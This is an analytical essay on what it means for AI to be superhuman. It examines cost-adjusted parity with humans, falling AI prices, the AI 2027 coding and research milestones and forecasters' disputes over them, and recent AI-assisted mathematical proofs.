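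Suppose a test has five questions that cost humans $10, $20, $40, $80 and $160, and an AI solves three of them. The cheapest three cost $70 in total. The two unsolved questions add $40 each, so the AI may use up to $150 of computing on the whole test.

Step 3 includes money for failed questions because people also spend money on questions they fail. The rule compares the AI with a team that gives up on any question after spending $40. That team would solve the first three questions for $70 and waste $40 on each of the other two, which again makes $150.

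The AI's allowance doesn't depend on which questions it solves. If it solved the three hardest, which would cost humans $280 to solve, its allowance would still be $150. This puts a system at a disadvantage if its strengths differ from people's, as AI systems' strengths often do.

The survey separately requires that the AI have no unfair advantage over the humans who took the test. This condition limits the use of PASS@k, in which an AI makes many attempts and an automatic grader keeps the best. The survey allows PASS@k on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, because the humans could also see their scores as they worked. It would be unfair on an exam where people hand in one answer without knowing whether it is right. Where PASS@k is allowed, the AI's cost still includes all its attempts.

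The rule leaves out the cost of checking answers, because a benchmark's automatic grader costs almost nothing to run. It also sets no time limit. In their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic count a task as a success only if the AI finishes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a human.

### What AI work has cost

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example of a model failing cost parity, at about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle. If it costs $5 to have a human solve each puzzle, the Human Cost Parity rule allows $500 for a set of 100, whatever the score, but o3 used about $300,000.

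That was an extreme case even in late 2024. In METR's data from early 2025, which cover mostly software tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that AI systems were about 30 times cheaper than humans on the median task and about 5 times faster on average. They read the cost figure off a chart by eye. They think the average saving was much smaller, perhaps 5 to 10 times, because a few expensive runs can raise an average without changing the median. The average is the better guide for a company with a backlog of work, because it has to pay for the expensive runs too.

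*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found similar gaps in a wider range of computer work. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people, making them about 8.5 times as fast. Human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 per attempt, depending on the model, whether or not it succeeded. If checking were free, the $2.39 agent would need to succeed at least 10% of the time to be cheaper than the human, or 35% if checking each attempt cost a quarter of the human's fee.

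### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

Short tasks may make AI systems look more cost-effective than they are on long ones. The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly, but METR wants to find the best performance a model can reach, so it gives models more compute than they need. If the longest tasks require very large compute budgets, a model could have a long time horizon and still be too expensive to use on tasks of that length.

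Toby Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines this using what he calls an agent's hourly cost. This is the cost of having a model do a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $26, its hourly cost is $13, even if the model finishes the task in ten minutes.

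Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows with its budget. Each model has a budget at which a dollar buys the most human hours of work, with diminishing returns beyond it. At that budget, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the models' limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising exponentially.

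Ord also cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newest models from those of an older, expensive one, so the newest models' true costs might be several times lower.

A later analysis on LessWrong found a bigger problem with Ord's method, which divided the budget needed to reach a time horizon by the length of that horizon. METR fits the horizon to results on tasks of many lengths, including some much longer than the horizon. A budget large enough for GPT-5 to succeed on some four-hour tasks is far more than it needs for tasks of one or two hours, on which its median successful run cost $1.29. The analysis concluded that Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost of a success by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model.

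The same analysis used METR's data on individual runs and found that successful runs near a model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of what a human would, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. When it counted any run that cost more than 1/32 of the human cost as a failure, the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

The LessWrong analysis is more convincing about the level of costs, because it uses the price of actual runs, while Ord had to infer prices from a curve. Its weakness is that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make 3% too low for typical work. This matters less for the trend, unless the effect has grown stronger with newer models. Neither analysis includes the cost of checking the output. At 3% of human cost and a 50% success rate, each success costs an average of 6% of the human price before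 checking. If checking each attempt takes a quarter of the time a human would need to do the task, the total rises to 56%.

### How fast the price is falling

An AI that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

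The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other measures show prices falling more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that adjusts for the quality of the models on sale, as statisticians do for computers. The index fell about 40% a year per token between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 70% a year, but the average price buyers paid fell only 17%.

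These studies' results differ mainly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who wants the same score every year and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. The price indexes cover the whole market, including expensive models, and the average price paid also reflects which models buyers choose. Roodman and Bye's measure is the relevant one for parity on a fixed task. But an exam question is a poor stand-in for a long piece of work, where an agent may use many more tokens than its rival. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to rule one out.

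Falling prices also reduce only part of the cost of a result. If the price of the $20 attempt in the programming example were divided by 13, an accepted result would cost $203 instead of $240 with one hour of checking. With four hours of checking, it would cost $803, still slightly more than the programmer. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article distinguished the price of thought from the "price of trust", which includes retries, checks and a person's approval, and predicted that the price of trust would fall much more slowly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task separately from the cost of verifying it. More computing lowers the cost of automation, while the cost of verification depends on human skill and on how long mistakes take to show.

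### Speed, working time and parallel copies

"Ten times faster" can refer to elapsed time, which is how long the buyer waits, or to working time, which is the total time all the workers spend. The two differ when several copies of an AI work at once. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), an AI system matched passages of 452 classical texts with their translations. Its most careful procedure took 25.1 hours of working time, and its simplest took 9.7. The researchers ran four tasks at a time, so with the work evenly divided, the careful procedure would take a little over 6 hours of elapsed time, less than the simplest would take doing the texts one by one. It would still cost about five times as much as the simplest, because running tasks at the same time doesn't reduce the cost of each one.

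Running more agents doesn't always substitute for running a faster one. An agent that is 30 times faster than a person can do 30 tasks in the time the person takes to do one, if there are that many to do. Thirty agents that each work at human speed can also do 30 separate tasks in that time, but they can't necessarily finish a single task 30 times sooner. If a fifth of the task has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, 30 agents are only 4.4 times faster than one, even if the rest is divided perfectly among them. This is one reason it matters that *AI 2027* sets separate 30-fold requirements for its superhuman coder's speed and number of copies.

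Money can buy speed in a similar way. The cost of a run is its price per second times the number of seconds it takes. Lifland and Jurkovic give the example of an AI that becomes 30 times cheaper per task while its price per second doubles, which means it must be finishing in a sixtieth of the time. In the price data they examined, though, most of the savings came from cheaper computing, not faster work. When cost fell 300-fold, speed rose only about 3.5-fold. To turn the rest of that saving into speed, a company would have to run more copies, which again requires work that can be divided.

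Retries are easy to run in parallel. In the programming example, the company could start four attempts at once, with a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. The AI part of the work would take no longer than a single attempt. The four attempts would cost $80 instead of an average of $40, a small price for the time saved. But the programmer would still have to check them one after another.

That check soon becomes the limit. If each check takes an hour, a programmer can check eight attempts in an eight-hour day and accept four. The company then gets four results a day instead of the one it used to get, whether it runs ten agents or ten thousand. If each check takes four hours, the programmer can check two attempts and accept one, which is no better than doing the task by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point: "Review capacity does not expand because an agent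 fleet can produce more patches." More agents help only if the company also hires reviewers, shortens the checks or accepts some work unchecked.

### Does cheap parity deserve the word?

Some people think an AI is superhuman if it matches human quality faster or at a lower price. In a LessWrong discussion about AI coding, one participant argued that being better at coding means getting working code finished sooner. Colleagues would call a programmer superhuman for producing a week's work of ordinary quality every morning. Employers also care about price. Monperrus applies a similar test to people, calling a person "AI-competitive" at a task if the best AI gives no better output for the same money.

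Another participant replied by asking whether a code editor is better at coding than a programmer because it has a refactoring command. Many editors have this command, which restructures code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function everywhere a program uses it. It does in a second what might take a person an hour, and it makes fewer mistakes. The same objection applies to a pocket calculator, which matches human quality at arithmetic for almost no money. If "superhuman" covers calculators, we learn very little about a new AI system when someone calls it superhuman.

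One answer is to accept that a code editor is superhuman at renaming functions, since almost any program is superhuman at a narrow enough task. But renaming functions is only a small part of coding, so an editor that is superhuman at it is still far from matching humans at coding as a whole.

A second answer is to count the time people spend giving instructions. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours restructuring a program, seven of them deciding what to change and one making the changes. An editor command that makes the changes instantly speeds up the job by only 14%, because the programmer still has to make every decision. When Claude built an Android app for Brendan Long from a single prompt, it made most of the decisions itself. The editor and Claude therefore score very differently if the measured task starts from what the user wants. The difference is one of degree, though, because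 Claude also needs direction on larger projects. The more direction a person has to give, the more Claude resembles a very good refactoring command.

These answers deal with the calculator, but a harder objection is that parity depends on prices that have nothing to do with ability. In the programming example with one-hour checks, the AI is cheaper than the human only where programmers earn more than $6.67 an hour, so the same model producing the same code would be superhuman in one country and not in another. It could also stop being superhuman if its maker raised the price. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article noted that AI companies have sold their services at a loss, so some systems may have parity only because investors are paying part of the bill.

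Whether AI is cheaper than a person depends on wages and prices. That suits an employer's decision, which depends on them too, but it is a good reason to leave price out of the definition of "superhuman" if we want to know what AI can do. There is a stronger case for including speed, because a programmer can agree to work for less but can't do eight hours of work in ten minutes at any salary.

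## The milestones that forecasters use: superhuman coder and automated coder

Lifland and Jurkovic define the *superhuman coder* (SC) of *AI 2027* by what an AI company could do with 5% of its computing budget. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must, on average, do the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

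### The definition, clause by clause

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion document about what happens after the milestone, divides AI research into choosing experiments and implementing them. Choosing means having ideas, deciding which to try first and working out what the results imply. Implementing means writing the code, running it and monitoring the results. A superhuman coder has to be able to implement experiments, but it doesn't have to be able to choose them.

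"The company's best engineer" refers to several people, because one engineer may be the best at making code run faster on a chip and another at preparing training data. On average, the agents must match each of these top engineers in that engineer's specialty.

The 30-fold speed requirement applies to finished tasks. If the best engineer needs a 160-hour working month for a task, an agent must finish it in about 5 hours 20 minutes. An agent that writes code 100 times as fast as a person could still fail this test if it has to redo most of the code.

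Lifland and Jurkovic require 30 agents for every research engineer, while Kokotajlo and Lifland require 30 for every researcher. If a company has twice as many researchers as engineers, the second definition requires twice as many agents.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% of computing because they expected AI companies to be using about that share to automate research by the time a superhuman coder arrived. The milestone therefore depends on the company as well as the model. A company just short of the required number of agents could reach it by buying more chips, then fall short again by hiring engineers, which raises the required number.

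The definition does not require two abilities that people might expect of something called superhuman. One is research taste, since an SC could perfectly implement experiments that aren't worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first SC would have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at the 25th percentile, but neither level is part of the definition. The other is the ability to produce better work than the best engineer. An SC's code need only be as good as that engineer's, as long as the SC writes it 30 times faster. In the terms used here, the milestone is cost-adjusted parity with the best engineer, plus a very large margin on speed and number of copies.

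### Thirty times cheaper, or nine hundred?

To have an SC, a company with 1,000 engineers must be able to run 30,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Together they would do as much work as 900,000 copies of that engineer. If 5% of the company's computing costs the same as its 1,000 engineers, it gets 900 times as much work for the same money. This slightly understates the gain, because most of the engineers aren't as good as the best one.

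Lifland and Jurkovic treat the gap as 30-fold. In their forecast, an SC must do tasks "30x faster and 30x cheaper than the best human researchers", and they estimate how long an AI that costs as much as a human would take to become 30 times cheaper. If its price per second stays the same, an AI that becomes 30 times cheaper per task also becomes 30 times faster, so one improvement meets both conditions. But each agent then costs as much per second as an engineer, and the company needs 30 agents per engineer, so its bill for agents would be 30 times its bill for engineers.

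The two figures are therefore special cases of one formula:

required fall in cost = 900 / (cost of 5% of computing ÷ cost of the engineers)

The required fall is 900-fold if the two budgets are equal, and 30-fold if the computing costs 30 times as much as the engineers. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the leading company in 2027 will have computing power equal to 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to run, 5% of that computing power costs about $8.8 billion a year. If the company's 1,000 engineers cost $1 million each a year, the computing costs 8.8 times as much as the engineers, and the required fall is about 100-fold.

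FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed their own estimates to Lifland and Jurkovic's document, considered three cases. The aggressive case requires only a 30-fold fall in cost, which takes about 10.5 months if prices fall 50-fold a year. The most cautious case requires a 900-fold fall, which takes about three years at 10-fold a year, but FutureSearch thought that case too conservative. In the middle case, the AI starts near human cost and is already five times as fast. It still needs a sixfold gain in speed, so the required fall in cost is 180-fold (6 × 30).

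These disagreements affect the timing less than one might expect, because price falls compound. A 900-fold fall takes only twice as long as a 30-fold one, since 900 is 30 times 30. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a 900-fold fall would take about 32 months and a 30-fold fall about 16 months.

Speed and number are also partly interchangeable. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 5% of their imagined company's computing power could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher. They count these as equivalent to 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best humans, or four copies for each fast agent. That would be enough for a company with up to about 1,670 researchers, but only if four copies can divide a task well enough to finish it in a quarter of the time.

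### Why the bar was set there

Forecasters wanted a milestone for coding because they expected automated coding to speed up AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland says the group forecast coding automation first because automated AI research might then lead very quickly to AI that outperforms people at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to automate coding before it automated choosing experiments, because there is far more code to train on and it is easier to tell whether code works.

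They measure the effect with a *progress multiplier*. If a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in five weeks without AI, the multiplier is 5. Jurkovic's median estimate for a superhuman coder was 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40. *Takeoff Forecast* uses 5.

These multipliers are small beside the speedup in coding, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100-fold for a company with an SC. Most of the gain disappears because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The multiplier comes from using the extra coding labour to get more out of the same chips:

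- The company can give its most important project all the chips for a while, because the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Researchers can redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2 times).
- Agents can catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Agents that are copies of one another share blind spots, which may cancel some of the gain (0.8 to 1 times).

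Together these give a multiplier of about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5. All the ranges are guesses, and there is some reason to think they are too high. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same method to an AI that can also choose experiments, they got a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as implausible. They used 25 instead, based mainly on surveys of researchers.

If waiting for experiments is what limits research, most of the speedup that the SC was meant to mark would arrive before coding became 30 times faster. Suppose coding takes up 80% of a project's time and the rest of the work doesn't get faster. Coding 10 times faster makes the project 3.6 times faster, coding 30 times faster makes it 4.4 times faster, and even instant coding makes it only 5 times faster.

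### The automated coder

By December 2025, AI Futures' main coding milestone was a weaker one, the *automated coder* (AC). If a company had an AC today, the AC alone would be as productive as the company's human coders would be without any AI. Like an SC, it may use 5% of the company's computing. But for the company with 1,000 engineers, an AC has to match only those 1,000 people, while an SC has to match a workforce in which everyone is as good as the best engineer, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies.

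The SC definition speeds up and multiplies the humans in the comparison, which is easy to misread. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, first took the SC to be the weaker milestone because he thought the AI needed 30 times the speed and 30 times the number just to equal an ordinary workforce. Lifland then explained the definition to him.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AC more informally, as the point at which an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. In principle, this matches the formal definition, which sets the threshold at the point where AI alone becomes more productive than humans alone. A company that had to choose between the two would prefer AI from that point on.

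A real company might cross the two thresholds at different times, for several reasons:

- **Cost.** With the prices assumed above, 5% of the computing costs $8.8 billion and the engineers cost $1 billion. If both do the same amount of work, a company that cares about money would sooner give up the AI, so the lay-off point comes later.
- **More computing.** The lay-off wording has no 5% limit. A company willing to spend 20% of its computing on coding agents might be able to do without its engineers earlier.
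- **Lost practice.** Engineers who have relied on AI for years may work badly without it, which makes giving it up more painful and brings the lay-off point forward. Lifland excludes this effect by assuming that people could return to working without AI with little difficulty.
- **Other duties.** Engineers also help decide what to build and notice when a project is going wrong. A company would lose this too if it laid them off, so it might wait longer.

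The formal version is better for forecasting because it fixes the budget and the human comparison. Neither version is easy to observe, though, because no company has to choose between all its engineers and all its AI. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that the milestone had been reached, and whether AI might speed up development 10-fold or 100-fold before companies could do without their engineers.

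The AI Futures Project's own estimates imply that AI would speed up software engineers more than 10-fold before an automated coder (AC) arrives. The group's delayed second-quarter update for 2026 estimates this speedup, or coding uplift, at the moment an AC arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is 20, and the group's full model gives 32 in its median case. Engineers using AI would then be 20 or 32 times as productive as engineers without it, even though AI working alone would only match engineers working without AI.

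This makes sense if the AI's skills are very uneven. Suppose a project would take the human engineers 100 days without AI. The AI can do 95 days' worth of the work almost instantly, but needs 100 days to do the other 5 days' worth. Working alone, it finishes in 100 days, just as the humans would, so it qualifies as an AC. If the engineers do the part it is bad at, the project takes 5 days, an uplift of 20.

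A company in this position would have good reason to keep its engineers, because its projects would take 20 times as long without them. AI Futures describes an AC as "replacing the project's entire coding staff" only in the sense that the company could manage as well without them as it once did without AI. Lifland says in the interview that humans would still be useful after the milestone and that uplift would probably be very high by then.

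An AC can also fail the test of cost-adjusted parity. If 5% of a company's computing costs 8.8 times as much as its engineers, an AC may cost 8.8 times as much as the engineers whose output it matches. An SC would pass at those prices, because it must do each unit of work for about a hundredth of what the engineers cost. The AI Futures Project calls the SC "similar but somewhat stronger" than the AC. "Somewhat" is reasonable for the time between the two milestones if costs keep falling quickly, but the SC does at least 900 times as much work as the AC on the same share of computing.

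### The superhuman AI researcher

The next milestone changed in the same way but kept its name. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland defined a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) as an AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents. Unlike an SC, it has to choose experiments as well as implement them. In the December 2025 version, AI Futures dropped both 30-fold requirements. A SAR now only has to qualify as an AC and match the best researcher's taste. It can use 5% of the company's computing power for coding and another 1% to match that taste.

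This also makes the coding half of the milestone easier, because the new SAR has to match only the output of the company's ordinary coders, while the original had to code like its best people. The coding milestone lost the word "superhuman" when its requirements were lowered, but the research milestone kept it. A forecast for "superhuman AI researcher" from April 2025 is therefore about a different system than one from 2026.

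The 30-fold requirements for speed and number had accounted for most of the original SAR's estimated effect. In one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculations, making every researcher 30 times faster speeds up progress only about 7-fold, because each researcher then has a thirtieth as much computing per hour of thought. Adding 30 times as many researchers gives another factor of 3, so speed and number together contribute a factor of about 21. Making everyone as good as the best researcher contributes a factor of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce the total to about 26 because copies think alike.

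The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in a company where everyone matched the best person than in one where everyone was at the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that moving from today's mix of ability to a company where everyone matched the best would give about half of that gain. The survey is too small to establish the size of the effect, but it shows that much of the old SAR's power came from being fast and numerous.

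### FutureSearch's objections

FutureSearch accepted the SC as a milestone but thought it was much further away. In their main model, all the forecasters started from an AI that matched the best humans on METR's RE-Bench tasks. These tasks take a skilled person about eight hours, involve around 500 lines of code and come with a score that the agent can check as it works. The forecasters then estimated how much more progress it would take to get from that AI to an SC. The table gives their median estimates in months at the pace of progress in 2024.

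| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than the others did, but doubted whether long tasks in a test resemble the work of engineers at an AI company. Schwarz sets out its case in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. A superhuman coder would have to change more than 20,000 lines of code in projects of more than 500,000 lines. Lifland treated this as roughly a fourfold increase in difficulty, which AI would reach as existing trends continued. Schwarz argues that such changes differ in kind from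 small ones, and that an AI might need to learn from artificial examples of good large changes, which could be slow to produce.

The biggest disagreement was about feedback. On RE-Bench, agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. FutureSearch thought a substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting settings and watching the score. At an AI company, an engineer may get only a vague description of what to build, with no tests to show whether it works. Schwarz adds that if a task takes a person six months, developers may need about that long to produce training examples or check an AI's attempts, which would slow training.

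Jurkovic had some evidence that the gap was smaller. METR's data separate tidy tasks from messier ones, which have less clear feedback. On tasks that take people less than an hour, the best model in early 2025 did about as well on the messy tasks as models had done on the tidy ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Jurkovic also expected an AI that could handle huge projects to have learned much of this skill on the way. But even METR's messier tasks had to be clear enough to score, so the lag on real work could be longer. Lifland, who estimated 6 months, admitted being repeatedly surprised by how much faster AI improved on easily checked tests than in practical use.

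The large figure for "anything else" reflects another difficulty, coordinating many agents. Humans still choose the direction of research when a company has an SC, but even a narrow request, such as making one piece of code run faster, means the agents must agree on an approach, divide the work and fit the pieces together. The SC's definition makes this harder by requiring 30 agents for every engineer.

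In the AXRP interview, Lifland says that Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal found real problems in the original forecast and that the group corrected them, but rejects titotal's view that this kind of forecasting has little value. Lifland also accepts that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to count as an AC or SC, and considers this unavoidable until there is a trend that more of them trust. Lifland's own forecast for the SC had always been later than the model's, to allow for unknown difficulties, and in the AI Futures Project's 2026 update Lifland judges the later date more accurate.

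One commenter on titotal's critique defends the definition by arguing that if AI can't do the messy, open-ended parts of research engineering, the SC hasn't arrived, so the difficulty of those parts is a reason to expect it later. This keeps the definition consistent but makes the SC a worse signal of when research speeds up. An AI that could do everything except work without tests would never qualify, but a company could still get much of the speedup by having its engineers write tests.

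## What no human could do with any amount of time or money

With enough money, a company could match much of a superhuman coder's output without AI by hiring 900 top engineers for every engineer it has now. In its strictest sense, "superhuman" means an ability no human has, which excludes anything people could match by spending more. To apply this definition, we need to know what people could do with far more time and money than anyone has given them, which is harder to find out than what they have done.

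### An exact test

Let H(T, B) be the best result that people can reach on a task with time T and budget B, and let A be the AI's result. The AI has an ability no human has if

A > H(T, B) for every T and B allowed

Extra time or money can't make the best result worse, because people don't have to use it. So we only need to compare A with H at the largest T and B allowed. For example, if the task is to prove a theorem, the AI passes if it finds a proof and people with that much time and money would not.

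Quality superiority requires only the value of H for the conditions in which the human experts worked. H can rise when people have more time. On RE-Bench, for example, people scored far higher after eight hours than after two. The strict test depends on how high the best people would score after years of work.

H also depends on which tools people may use. If they may use AI, they can match the system under test every time by using it themselves. If they may not use even an ordinary computer, a spreadsheet could pass. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with experts who have 2010 technology, which includes ordinary computers but no modern AI. That is a sensible rule for H too.

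### Why the test needs a limit

With no limit on T and B, nothing can pass. Every program and every written proof is a finite string of characters, so people could list all strings in order of length and eventually reach any proof or program that an AI might write. They would know when they had reached a proof, because a fixed procedure can check a formal proof line by line. They could test the programs by running each one for a few steps at a time and returning to it later, so that a program that never stops wouldn't hold up the rest.

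Enough people with enough paper could even reproduce an AI model's exact output by hand eventually, because the model is a computer program. In a 2014 online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant noted that a person can carry out the steps of any program by hand, very slowly.

Neither method is practical. Suppose texts can use 100 different characters, and 8 billion people had each checked a billion texts per second since the Big Bang. They would have checked every text of up to 18 characters, which is only long enough for very simple programs, such as one that prints "Hello!"

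The test therefore needs a limit, and a single career of about 40 years is too low, because people routinely do together what none of them could do alone. About 100 mathematicians spent decades on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A one-career limit would count their combined work as superhuman.

Another possible limit is all the effort people have made so far. This is easy to apply, since the AI passes if it does a task nobody has done before, but the amount of effort varies enormously between problems. Mathematicians have worked on some questions for more than a century, while a puzzle written last week has had almost no attention, so an AI could pass just by being the first to try it.

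Genewein and colleagues use the same limit for every problem: tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years. With 30,000 experts at $200,000 a year each, B would be $60 billion. Nobody is likely to spend that on testing an AI, so H has to be estimated. This limit is still the most useful of the three, because it covers most of what people could realistically do if they badly wanted a result.

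The exact size of the team may not matter much if H flattens out. One member of the reading group counted significant scientific advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. Others replied that scientists had made the easy discoveries first. A graphene researcher said the field's first experiments were simple and won a Nobel prize, while each later one was much harder. On either account, ten times as many experts might improve the best result on one hard problem only a little.

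### Can speed become ability?

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. In terms of the test, speed is like giving people more T, a collective is like giving them more B, and only quality is above H by definition.

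Bostrom argues that each form could eventually build the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach". Humans have it too if they can build such a system, which is another reason not to count AI among their tools. The forms differ in what they can do directly. A collective does well when people can divide a problem and check the parts separately, but Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could write the equivalent of *In Search of Lost Time*. The reading group's notes suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, because it doesn't have to divide the work or explain it to colleagues. The possible exception is work that benefits from people with different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

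Speed can amount to ability when humans can't take longer to do a task. During the First World War, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour weather forecast by hand. A forecast is useless once the weather has arrived, so the time available (T) is limited. Richardson imagined overcoming this limit by spending more money (B) to seat 64,000 human calculators in one hall.

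Adding people doesn't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. With a trillion such steps, it would take a person about 32,000 years at one step per second, while a computer that does a billion steps per second would finish in 17 minutes. A car's airbag controller also has to act before any driver could react. In such cases speed is an ability that humans lack, but simple machines have had it for decades, so we learn little about AI from it. Few programming tasks have deadlines as short as the airbag's.

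A task can also be longer than a working life. In comments on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, one participant assumed that a software engineer works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on actual engineering. On that assumption, the longest task one person could finish would take ten years, so an AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would be superhuman, and one that did 200-year tasks would obviously be superhuman. Another participant disagreed because a human with good enough anti-ageing treatment could finish a 200-year task. This participant would call an AI superhuman only if it could do things that humans couldn't do in any amount of time, just as field mice could never do some things that people do easily.

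The first participant is right under the one-career limit. For a large team, the answer depends on the task. Twenty engineers can do 200 years of work in ten years if they can divide it, and people often finish work that others began. A 200-year task is beyond the team only if one person has to do all of it.

Breadth of knowledge is a more plausible way for current models to gain an ability that people lack. If a problem requires expertise in six fields and each takes ten years to learn, no one person can learn them all. Six experts could cover them, but one of them would still have to notice that an idea from one field solves a problem in another. With 1,000 fields, there are about 166 million combinations of three. If 30,000 experts met in groups of three and spent one working day on each combination, they would cover about 25 million in ten years. A model with knowledge of all 1,000 fields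 can look for connections without bringing experts together. This gives it an advantage over a large team, but the team may still be able to match it, because experts can guess which combinations are promising.

### Proofs that people already had

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents translated the mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had started a human-led effort to do the same in 2024, with five years of funding. People could probably have completed the translation, so the 11 days are evidence of the agents'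 speed.

Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups was a much bigger job. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the roughly 15,000-page proof in 24 days. For a rough estimate of H, we can use an earlier human project, in which a team led by Georges Gonthier took six years, until 2012, to formalize one part of the classification, originally a 255-page paper. At that pace, one team would need about 350 years for 15,000 pages, and 35 teams would need ten, which is far below the limit of tens of thousands of experts. The agents also exposed errors in the published arguments, but human teams would have found them too, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

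### Results that nobody had found

Discoveries are better candidates. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported, so people could follow every step. No human had found a disproof in 80 years, but most experts believed the conjecture and may not have looked very hard for one.

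The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's Fable model. The announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

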